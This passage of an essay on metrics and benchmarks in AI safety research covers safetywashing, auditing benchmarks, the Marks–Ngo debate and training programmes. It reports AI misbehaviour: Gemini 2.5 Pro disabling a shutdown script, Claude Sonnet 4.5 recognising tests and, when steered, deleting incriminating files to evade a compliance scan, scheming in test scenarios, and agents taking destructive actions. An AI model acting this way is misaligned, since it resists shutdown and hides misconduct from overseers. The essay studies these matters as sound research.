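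The history matters even if Cammarata is wrong about neurons. AxBench and the harmful-intent test compared SAEs with other ways of using a network's activations, but neither tested whether the network's neurons needed untangling. Researchers could therefore have improved or abandoned SAEs based on those tests without re-examining the circuit that had convinced them untangling was necessary.

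## Benchmark-chasing in machine learning and in safety research

Sparse autoencoders lost much of their appeal once people tested them on tasks with an outside measure of success. Such tests are routine in the rest of machine learning, where researchers have shared datasets and scoring rules since the 1980s. Critics have complained for decades that people work on the test instead of the problem. This complaint may apply differently to safety research, because people disagree much more about what makes a model safe than about what makes a speech transcript accurate.

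### What shared tests gave machine learning

Shared tests were first used to guard against wishful thinking. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces them to speech recognition and machine translation, after an influential critic had accused researchers of falling for glamorous theories and neglecting performance. Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework. The statistician David Donoho describes the framework as a public training dataset, competitors who each try to infer a prediction rule from it, and a referee who scores the rules.

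The framework let people who used to update their results twice a year check an idea every hour. Major breakthroughs were still rare, but everyone could see small improvements add up. Face recognition had a similar problem before a US government programme started a common test in 1993. Few groups had reported results on the same images, so nobody could properly compare their algorithms.

A shared test can be useful even if its scores are inaccurate. If its questions are harder than the ones users ask, every model scores too low, but the best model may still come first. Rankings are often more trustworthy than scores, though they can also depend on details of the test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its rankings with those from HELM, an earlier study, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are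 unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others that graded free-form answers by exact match. The lower figure is probably due to the two studies prompting models differently. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these figures are rough.

### When a test stands for a whole ability

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks help with well-defined tasks such as transcribing speech, but they object to treating a benchmark as a measure of general ability. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room", then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

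They compare the museum to two famous benchmarks, ImageNet for recognising objects in photographs and GLUE for understanding language. GLUE's developers collected 30 task proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed the list mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. The final tasks barely covered negation or the way context changes what a speaker means. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India.

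An average score can also hide what matters to users. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom might need 99%. Wagstaff also noted that many machine learning researchers had competed on iris and mushroom datasets with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

Benchmarks have changed which methods researchers work on. In the 1960s, AI researchers who tested their programs on chess found that the programs played better when they searched more moves ahead. Search methods came to dominate, and researchers neglected other problems and approaches. Sponsors have used this effect deliberately. The US government spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition test between 1993 and 1998, partly to attract researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted.

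But Raji and colleagues also say that the deep learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet. Its public competition gave supporters of neural networks, which had long been out of favour, a way to convince sceptics. So a benchmark can help an unpopular method get attention, then draw most of the field to it once it wins. Raji and colleagues argue from case studies and do not measure how concentrated research became, so their evidence is stronger on the gap between a test and the ability it is supposed to represent than on how much benchmarks narrowed the field.

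### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score is harder to check than a speech recognition score, because users can tell whether a speech recogniser works, while a safety score is supposed to predict harms that nobody has seen yet. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher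 always meant safer. They counted any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
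| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

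Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. A company could train a larger model, get a higher score on one of these benchmarks and advertise the result as safety progress, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

The choice of metric alone can make a more accurate model look better calibrated. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The first model gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The first scores better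 only because it is more accurate. In language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a metric that isolates calibration error had a correlation of 0.20.

A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something important for safety. But if larger models will have fewer misconceptions anyway, Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models will still have. They doubt that researchers would keep to a norm of comparing safety techniques on the same model to avoid safetywashing, because researchers who studied image recognition under corrupted inputs started with metrics that controlled for capability and later drifted away from them.

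Ren and colleagues claim too much about scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They note that models' scores on QuALITY and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlate with capability. But researchers use these questions to test whether a supervisor can get true answers out of a more knowledgeable model. The model's own score is not the result of such a test, so its correlation with capability doesn't show that the test measures capability. The figure of "around half" also depends on which benchmarks Ren and colleagues included.

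Later studies support part of their finding. Scores on benchmarks of what a model knows tend to correlate with capability, while scores on benchmarks of what it is inclined to do often don't. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of chat quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on harm, where a higher score is safer. Neither result shows that the benchmark measures safety well, since random scores would also have almost no correlation with capability.

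Desai and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 39 safety benchmarks, 17 capability benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. Those on ethics and bias, among others, correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this score as their only bias result when they release a model.

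The link to capability can also depend on how researchers score a test and which models they include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each is unsafe. R-Judge's main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

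The correlation between F1 and MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.76. The correlation between MMLU and how often models recognised harmless records was 0.16, but it had been 0.85 for the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested. Ren and colleagues' results are probably more stable, because they used 26 models and found similar patterns in a separate set of base models, but individual correlations could still change as new models appear.

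### Many benchmarks, few ways of testing

Even if many safety scores are poor proxies, the field may not be chasing a single target. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks, classed only seven as popular, and found that 137 had stale code repositories. Solanke thinks the main problem is fragmentation. For example, three of the benchmarks report a "safety score", but the term refers to not leaking forbidden information in one, an average of personalised safety ratings in another, and a weighted measure of medical safety in the third.

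The catalogue doesn't rule out concentration, though, because Solanke classed a benchmark as popular if it was a community standard or had many citations, and did not count how many researchers used each one. If most researchers use the same seven benchmarks, the field is concentrated however many others exist. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations though it remains an unreviewed preprint.

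Running the same models on several benchmarks gives better evidence against a single target. Li, Fung and colleagues (*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 2026) ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, the four benchmarks' rankings scored 0.10. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of the 18. A model can do well on AgentHarm by refusing a harmful task or by being too weak to finish it. These benchmarks test different behaviours, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But trying to raise one score would not necessarily involve the same work as trying to raise another.

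The benchmarks are more alike in method than in subject. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave. Of these, 34 run in simplified sandboxes, 28 score by fixed rules, 26 give the agent a limited set of tools and 24 don't measure whether the agent is still useful. Only three assess dispositions, meaning tendencies a model may have even when a test gives it no explicit opportunity to act on them.

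*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews a wider set of 210 safety benchmarks, most of them not about agents. It found that 81% test only for risks defined in advance, often with fixed prompts, and just two benchmarks look for unanticipated risks. About 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of items a model passes. On one benchmark, for example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Yu and colleagues multiplied its failure rates by how often each kind of request appears in real conversations. They estimated that it would fail on about one in 100,000 messages for self-harm and seven in 100,000 for hate, a larger relative difference than the refusal rates suggest. Neither estimate accounts for the severity of the harm.

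The way researchers score a benchmark also affects which models do well. Desai and colleagues analysed benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared format, such as multiple choice, was a better predictor than a shared subject of whether two benchmarks ranked models alike. When they divided the benchmarks only by whether a language model scored them, sharing a subject no longer made similar rankings more likely. Safety researchers can therefore study many topics and still miss the same failures because they test in the same few ways.

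Some of the missing tests are hard to build. In one study, removing a single tool from the agent's environment cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. A benchmark based on such a scenario has to fix these details, and its score may then depend more on them than on the model. Researchers are trying to build these tests anyway. All six autonomy and control benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue appeared in 2025 or 2026, and one ran more than 100,000 trials to see whether models would resist being shut down.

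Some other neglected problems would be fairly easy to test for. For example, an agent may summarise earlier messages when its memory fills up and lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting". This has already led agents to take destructive actions, but Li and colleagues found no benchmark for it. To score such a test, a researcher would only need to check whether the agent asked for confirmation.

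Developers may also leave out cases on which people disagree. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, and described several rounds of training and annotation to help them agree. Many developers exclude borderline items when their raters don't agree often enough. This makes scores more consistent but removes the cases where it is unclear what a safe model should do.

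The interviews also raise doubts about how much influence public benchmarks have. Several benchmark developers didn't know whether anyone used their work. Participants from industry said they relied on internal tests, attempts to break their systems, user logs and user feedback. One saw companies' published safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. If these five participants are typical, public benchmarks may influence what academics publish more than what companies build. They may not be, because the interviewers recruited them through professional contacts and social media.

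### Whether a young field should have fixed metrics

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn think interpretability researchers can start trusting metrics too early. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, March 2024), they warn that most scientists train in mature fields and bring habits that don't suit a new one. People in a mature field know what the standard measurements mean, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features at all.

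Anthropic's researchers use Anscombe's quartet to illustrate what a number can hide. Its four small datasets have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different on a graph. The researchers were once misled this way themselves, when a change to SAE training looked promising in the summary statistics. They realised the mistake only when they inspected individual features.

A metric is most useful for choosing between known hypotheses. Olah and Jermyn point out that a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain why the sun shines would have missed nuclear physics. A precise test could have ranked the theories available then, but it couldn't have produced the right one. They therefore want researchers to spend more time looking for patterns so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced them. Robert Hooke, for example, didn't need a significance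 test to show that the cells he saw through a microscope were real. Olah and Jermyn support using numbers where appropriate, but think metrics should be based on such observations and treated with scepticism at first.

Christopher Potts, who helped create AxBench, sympathises with criticism of benchmark-chasing but thinks that moving away from benchmarks makes it harder for outsiders to get attention. If an unconventional method does well on a benchmark, people will probably notice it. Without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep defending their assumptions. Potts admits to some resentment, since Anthropic's ideas always get noticed while Potts's own group usually has to win on a benchmark first.

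Potts also worries that a field can stay exploratory for too long. In linguistics, where Potts started out, Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism in 1995 as a "program" and not yet a theory, and linguists joke that it still hasn't become one more than 30 years later.

Potts shares the concern that benchmarks encourage people to refine old ideas, and suggests replacing benchmarks often. Potts's group built AxBench in a few months on a very small budget, so Anthropic could afford to make a new one every week. Frequent replacement would make it harder for the field to settle on one target, but somebody would still have to decide what each benchmark should measure. If large laboratories made most of them, they would also decide what outsiders had to compete on.

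The history of SAEs shows weaknesses in both positions. AxBench helped researchers outside the SAE movement get heard, but for more than a year, bad labels made SAEs look worse than they were. Inspecting features by eye was also unreliable, since SAEs can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Olah and Jermyn had warned about a similar problem with methods that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly uses. The highlighted patterns can look meaningful simply because the image has structure. Text has structure too, so a striking SAE feature may reflect the text more than the network.

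Olah and Jermyn's argument is strongest when researchers don't yet know what to measure. It is a much weaker reason for having delayed tests of SAEs as a way to steer models. Two months after their essay, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude without comparing it with a simple prompt, although that comparison would not have required an agreed theory of features.

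## Whether alignment research should have a number to raise

Olah and Jermyn think a young field can trust its metrics too soon. Sam Marks, who works on alignment auditing at Anthropic, argued in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) that this branch of alignment research could soon have a good metric. Auditing means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, and Marks proposed that auditing researchers build tools that raise the success rate of AI auditors on a standard set of test models.

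Marks compares alignment with other branches of machine learning. People who design network architectures try to lower a model's prediction error for a given training budget. People who design algorithms for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, try to raise the average reward in standard environments. Someone could game these metrics, but Marks says that this doesn't matter much in practice and that everyone agrees on roughly what counts as progress. Alignment researchers lack that agreement, so if a new method stops a model from flattering users but not from cheating on coding tasks, they may not know whether to call that progress on alignment.

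According to Marks, the lack of a metric hurts the field in four ways. It is hard to recruit people, and junior researchers are unsure what to work on. Nobody can tell which approaches are working, so researchers argue about it. The field defers to a few prominent people, who disagree with one another and have limited time to advise. And researchers get little sign of whether a project is going well until they publish it and see how others react.

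His main example is model diffing, which compares two versions of a model, such as those from before and after some training. Researchers usually describe their goal as finding out how the versions differ, and they judge a method by whether its output seems to match real differences. Marks would instead have them build a tool for an AI auditor. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. A diffing tool would count as useful if an auditor discovered this misalignment more often with the tool than when it could only question the model and search its training data.

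The same test could compare methods that disturb a model's activations, for example by adding random noise to see whether the model reveals something it would normally suppress. Each method's developers wrote their own evaluation, so it is hard to tell which method works best.

Marks wants to score the tools people use to examine models, whereas most safety benchmarks score the models themselves. Every test model has a planted flaw, so an auditor that reports nothing has failed.

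### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied under Marks's post that a "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argued that great science introduces new concepts, and that nobody can use a number to compare these with the old ones. He said that physicists after Galileo would have lost most of the later progress if they had picked some numbers to improve, because they could not have known which numbers mattered. He also blamed much of the alignment problem on machine learning researchers pursuing better scores instead of deep explanations of how AI systems think.

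Marks answered that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. In 1945, for example, atomic physicists showed that theirs was real by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He also thinks Ngo's argument would count against posing any concrete problem in advance, because a scientific revolution can make an unquantified problem irrelevant too. If concrete problems are worth posing despite that risk, Ngo has given no reason to exclude those with a score.

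Ngo accepts that a field should keep track of its unsolved problems, but argues that predicting which of them a great theory will solve is about as hard as inventing the theory. The history of physics gives both men some support. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with general relativity. So a revolutionary theory passed a test against a number that people already had. But some astronomers had tried to explain the number by looking for an unseen planet, and looking harder would not have led them to relativity.

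Marks's answer also doesn't address a difference between open problems and scores. Researchers rarely get credit for solving a tenth of an open problem, but they can get credit for every small gain in a score, so they have more reason to keep adjusting the methods they have. Marks sees measuring small gains as an advantage, because his metric would show gradual progress over many years.

Ngo next claims that bad metrics are worse than no metrics because they lead people astray. Marks strongly agrees, and says the same of bad concrete problems. He explains that he was proposing a particular metric after thinking about auditing for a long time, not urging people to introduce metrics in general. He wants to hear what is wrong with his metric. Ngo says only that any proxy for alignment that someone designs will be bad, given the nature of the problem.

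DeepMind's team spent months on SAE reconstruction error, which gives Ngo's view some support. But the team's remedy was to switch to another measure, whether SAEs helped with particular tasks.

Finally, Ngo thinks the four drawbacks Marks lists are signs of a productive field. He argues that junior researchers are unsure what to work on because the field is confusing, and that making them more confident would make their beliefs less accurate. He wants them to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and to learn to judge their own research. He also disagrees that researchers get no feedback until other people react to a paper, because every experiment gives them some.

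Marks replied that these may be normal features of a field without a paradigm, but that this doesn't make it bad to change them, and that the field is better off if someone finds a way to tell which approaches are working. That seems right, as long as the new metric provides real evidence. Juniors who become confident because everyone is improving the same number, as people did with reconstruction error, are worse off than juniors who know they are confused.

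### Whether the test models are good enough

Marks made several concessions that matter more for his proposal than the general argument does. In August 2025, researchers had only one good test environment for open-ended audits, a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Marks estimated that building it took 8 to 12 person-months. About 30% of that time probably went into getting a new training technique to work. He guessed that he could build another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 person-months.

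The environment also had flaws. Some of the model's training documents more or less stated its secret, so an auditor that found one had most of the answer. Anthropic's researchers also developed their auditors on the same model they used to test them, which normally makes a test result untrustworthy. Most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, so a developer who already knows the answer can easily nudge the auditor toward it by accident.

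Marks worries most that researchers will develop techniques that work only on model organisms, or work much better on them than on real models. He suggests also testing auditors on flaws that users found in released models, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the proposal was reasonable, has a similar worry. Today's models don't reliably hide their aims, so an auditor can often expose those aims just by trying to provoke bad behaviour. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. He adds that a tool could help AI auditors a great deal by saving them effort, but help human auditors only a little, because they could try harder instead.

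Fabien Roger thinks most of the value lies in building good model organisms, and much less in the AI auditor. He expects a given method to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never, so he thinks researchers should look for flaws that current methods cannot find, and then for a method that finds them. It seems much less important to him whether a tool raises an auditor's success rate from 50% to 60%. Marks agreed that the model organisms are the hard part, but said that AI auditors make the test repeatable, because a researcher can run a fresh one several times during a project, while a person who has learned the answer can't take the test again.

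AuditBench has since given some evidence on these points. Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, released its 56 models seven months after the exchange, so auditing researchers no longer have to rely on a single test model. Some results look like what Roger predicted. In one group of models that subtly oppose AI regulation, the auditor never found the behaviour by default, but found it 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about a model's activations. An average over all 14 behaviours hides jumps like this, so researchers who look only at the average could overlook a tool that solves one part of the problem.

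Greenblatt's concern also looks justified. The two best tools work by prompting the target model in many different ways, which is the kind of method he expects to fail on more dangerous systems. Auditors also found a planted behaviour much more easily when the model had learned it from synthetic documents than from sample conversations. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how researchers made the test models, and nobody knows which method of planting a flaw best imitates one that arises unintentionally.

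*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) covers the kind of work in Marks's main example. One of its two methods isolates the planted behaviour by keeping only the strongest direction of the change that fine-tuning made to each of the model's weight matrices. But a flaw that develops during ordinary training, while the model is also learning many other things, may not be concentrated in those directions. If it isn't, this method is the sort of technique Marks warned about.

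### DeepMind's proxy tasks

In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and their DeepMind team proposed a looser policy, under which each project has its own measure of success. Researchers first choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, which the team calls a North Star. One example is to stop future models from acting differently during tests. Researchers can't study future models, so they choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress toward the goal. They might take a model that behaves differently in tests and try to suppress the difference.

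A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince researchers that they had made progress toward the goal. The DeepMind team thinks that reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test because it isn't tied to a clear goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that an objective proxy task helps researchers find out whether an insight is true, while the goal helps them find out whether it is useful.

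The task can be as simple as a prediction. Suppose a researcher thinks a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. Removing that direction should then make the model comply with harmful requests, and anyone can check whether it does.

The policy also lets researchers follow their curiosity without a proxy task if they start somewhere likely to matter, such as the transcripts from a new model's training. But they should set a time limit, and the DeepMind team aims for two weeks. When the time is up, they look for an objective task that confirms what they have found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on, and Smith and colleagues advise against extending the limit more than once.

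Researchers should also try the simplest methods first. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They began by reading the model's written reasoning, which showed that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They stopped there and used no interpretability tools. Researchers who work this way are less likely to choose a question because it suits a software library they already have.

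Some successful researchers work differently. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told the DeepMind team that objective tasks are useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. They came up with concrete tasks only after finding it, such as using it to make the model harder to jailbreak.

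Smith and colleagues admit that this project might have made no progress if it had started with proxy tasks. They think Lindsey's team can risk exploring because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement, and they expect few of their readers to have both. They may be right, but we can't tell from one team's success how much access, judgement or freedom from deadlines contributed to it.

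A more basic objection is that researchers following the policy get no warning when a proxy stops tracking its goal. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They tell researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could fail, and to change it if it no longer tracks the goal. But the goal usually concerns models that don't exist yet, so researchers have to judge whether the proxy still tracks it without being able to study those models. A falling score would at least make them look for a problem, but the score may keep rising after the proxy has stopped working.

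### When the misalignment score fell to zero

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test with 100 scenarios, each giving the model an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. In one, an AI assistant learns that a compliance scan may uncover its misconduct, and that it can delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none, but Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test.

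Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test. They recorded its activations for the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They took the difference between the two, then pushed the model's activations toward "real" as it worked through the test. They repeated this with three other pairs of prompts and ten SAE features. All of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Most produced misaligned actions in 0–5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Ten random directions produced none, so disturbing the model's activations was not enough to cause misaligned actions.

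Smith and colleagues take this case to show that the tests had been measuring whether the model recognised them, not its alignment, but the results support a weaker conclusion. Even the highest rate was below Sonnet 4's. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 rose from zero to only a few per cent when the researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. On a test about financial crimes, it stayed at zero. Recognising tests seems to explain much of the improvement in one case and little in the others, though the researchers may not have suppressed this recognition completely.

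The 8% figure isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour either, because the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention to produce the largest effect they could without making the model incoherent. They also couldn't rule out that some of their directions related to ethics as well as to testing. When the model deleted the incriminating files, it didn't discuss the decision, which may mean that the intervention had simply impaired its reasoning.

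If Anthropic had told its staff to lower this score, they could have reported complete success. The case is good evidence for Marks and Ngo's shared view that a bad metric can be worse than none. It is weaker evidence against the metric Marks proposed, because an auditor that finds nothing wrong with a model organism gets no credit. But Marks also wants to test auditors on flaws that arise naturally, where finding nothing could again mean either that the model is fine or that the auditor missed something.

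Anthropic's researchers noticed the problem partly because the model wrote down its suspicions, but they may not always have that evidence. In the scenario with the incriminating files, Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned a test before the intervention, yet the intervention changed its behaviour, which suggests that it can recognise a test without saying so. Curiosity also helped, since according to Smith and colleagues the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. The researchers could not sensibly have used the result as a target, because that would have meant trying to make the model misbehave as much as possible.

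Anthropic's training may have contributed to the problem. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that it trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios resembling these tests. Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. But when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, misaligned behaviour increased only slightly, and only in a few settings. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, welcomes the change in training and argues that developers should not train on artificial temptations if they also use them for testing. Hua guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

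Tests of this kind need frequent repair or replacement. Anthropic withheld the full results of a similar set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust the tests to represent real situations, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. It also stopped using such tests as its main evidence about Opus 4.5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Marks had predicted that test environments would have to change as AI does. A field that organises itself around a score therefore has to keep paying people to check that the score still measures what it was meant to.

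### Two pictures of progress

Evidence could settle several of the disagreements. To test whether success on planted flaws carries over to natural ones, researchers could rank auditing tools on AuditBench and again on released models with known flaws. If the rankings were similar, Greenblatt would have less reason to worry. Researchers could also test Roger's expectation that methods nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. They could test Ngo's claim that juniors do worse research when given a target too, but a fair comparison would take years.

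Other disagreements come from different ideas about how science makes progress. When DeepMind's team announced its policy, Ngo objected that people can almost never say in advance how an important breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have done so before they had their theories. Ngo called for more scientific work on alignment, rather than engineering. By scientific work he meant research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, would let people know beforehand that a system was aligned.

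Rohin Shah, who also works at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental. He thinks what Ngo calls engineering substantially reduces the risk overall, though some of it could do harm. Ngo accepts that it might reduce the risk but thinks this would take luck, and he is unsure whether much of it does more good than harm.

Someone who agrees with Shah can accept an imperfect auditing score, because tools that catch more flaws are worth having even if nobody fully understands the models. Someone who agrees with Ngo thinks the score might rise for years without bringing anyone closer to knowing whether a powerful system is safe. Historical examples won't easily settle the disagreement, since Ngo can cite Einstein and Marks can cite the atomic bomb. Kuhn thought a science needs both precise puzzles and occasional revolutions, but researchers can't tell from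 his account which one their field needs now.

Ngo's complaint is partly about how the advice affects junior researchers. He expects that Marks, in his own research, builds sophisticated ideas of how and why different techniques work. A researcher with such ideas can treat an auditing score as one clue among many, but a junior researcher who reads that the job is to raise the score may never learn to do anything else.

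## Training programmes and the spread of standard recipes

Ngo's worry about junior researchers depends partly on how they learn the job. Many now start in training programmes that last from a few weeks to a few months. These programmes could spread standard recipes through their exercises, short projects, choice of mentors and the skills they select for.

### How newcomers enter the field

ARENA is a course in London for people who can already program and want technical jobs in AI safety. It received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 session, which 26 people finished. Almost half of the 26 had a doctorate or were working on one. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, then a week on a project of their own. Six of the 26 left with full-time jobs in AI safety, all arranged before the course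 began. Most of the others were applying for such jobs or planned to.

MATS pairs fellows with mentors for full-time research. Its *Summer 2026* page describes a programme of 10 to 12 weeks with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, covering subjects from interpretability and cybersecurity to policy. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one. According to MATS, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

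SPAR is part-time and remote, and its projects last three months. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, up from just over 80 in the previous round. More than 30 of those earlier projects were on policy, and SPAR expected to take more than 200 people that round. At LASR Labs, teams of three or four spend 13 weeks writing an academic-style paper. Anthropic has its own Fellows Program, and its fellows' work includes a new type of sparse autoencoder (SAE).

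Newcomers can also start with theory. One MATS mentor works on agent foundations, studying when people can justifiably trust an AI system. The Alignment Research Center takes MATS fellows who are strong in mathematics to work on a theory of how neural networks behave. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) for more "agenda incubators" like Refine and the PIBBSS × Iliad residency, which help people develop new research directions.

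### Exercises as worked examples

ARENA's exercises work much like the solved problems that Kuhn called exemplars. In the interpretability week, participants replicate results from key papers. They learn to use TransformerLens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and study a famous circuit that a model uses to identify who received something in a sentence. In the evaluations week, they build tests with Inspect. Participants' average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

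ARENA's exercises are free online, and other programmes use them. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time course built on ARENA's curriculum, with sessions every Saturday. A few popular exercises can therefore give many newcomers the same idea of what a research project looks like.

Some participants in the 2026 course wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. This gap matters because students can learn to follow a recipe without learning to judge its results, and researchers themselves were late to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

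The most direct account of juniors who knew only one recipe comes from Potts, who recalls some who thought SAEs were the only approach. He says that from about May 2024 to March 2025, people who talked about mechanistic interpretability often meant only SAEs, as if "carpentry" meant "hammers", and that the juniors were baffled when he suggested another tool might suit some jobs better. This is one person's observation, and Potts doesn't say where these researchers had trained, so they may have picked up the idea from papers and online discussion instead of a course.

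After its January 2026 course, ARENA completed its largest curriculum expansion yet, adding exercises on probes, activation oracles and AI agents that investigate other models. A new chapter covers subjects such as why narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned. SAEs are still in the interpretability week, but now as one method among several. Even so, one participant in the next course asked whether ARENA should spend less time on interpretability, given changing priorities in industry.

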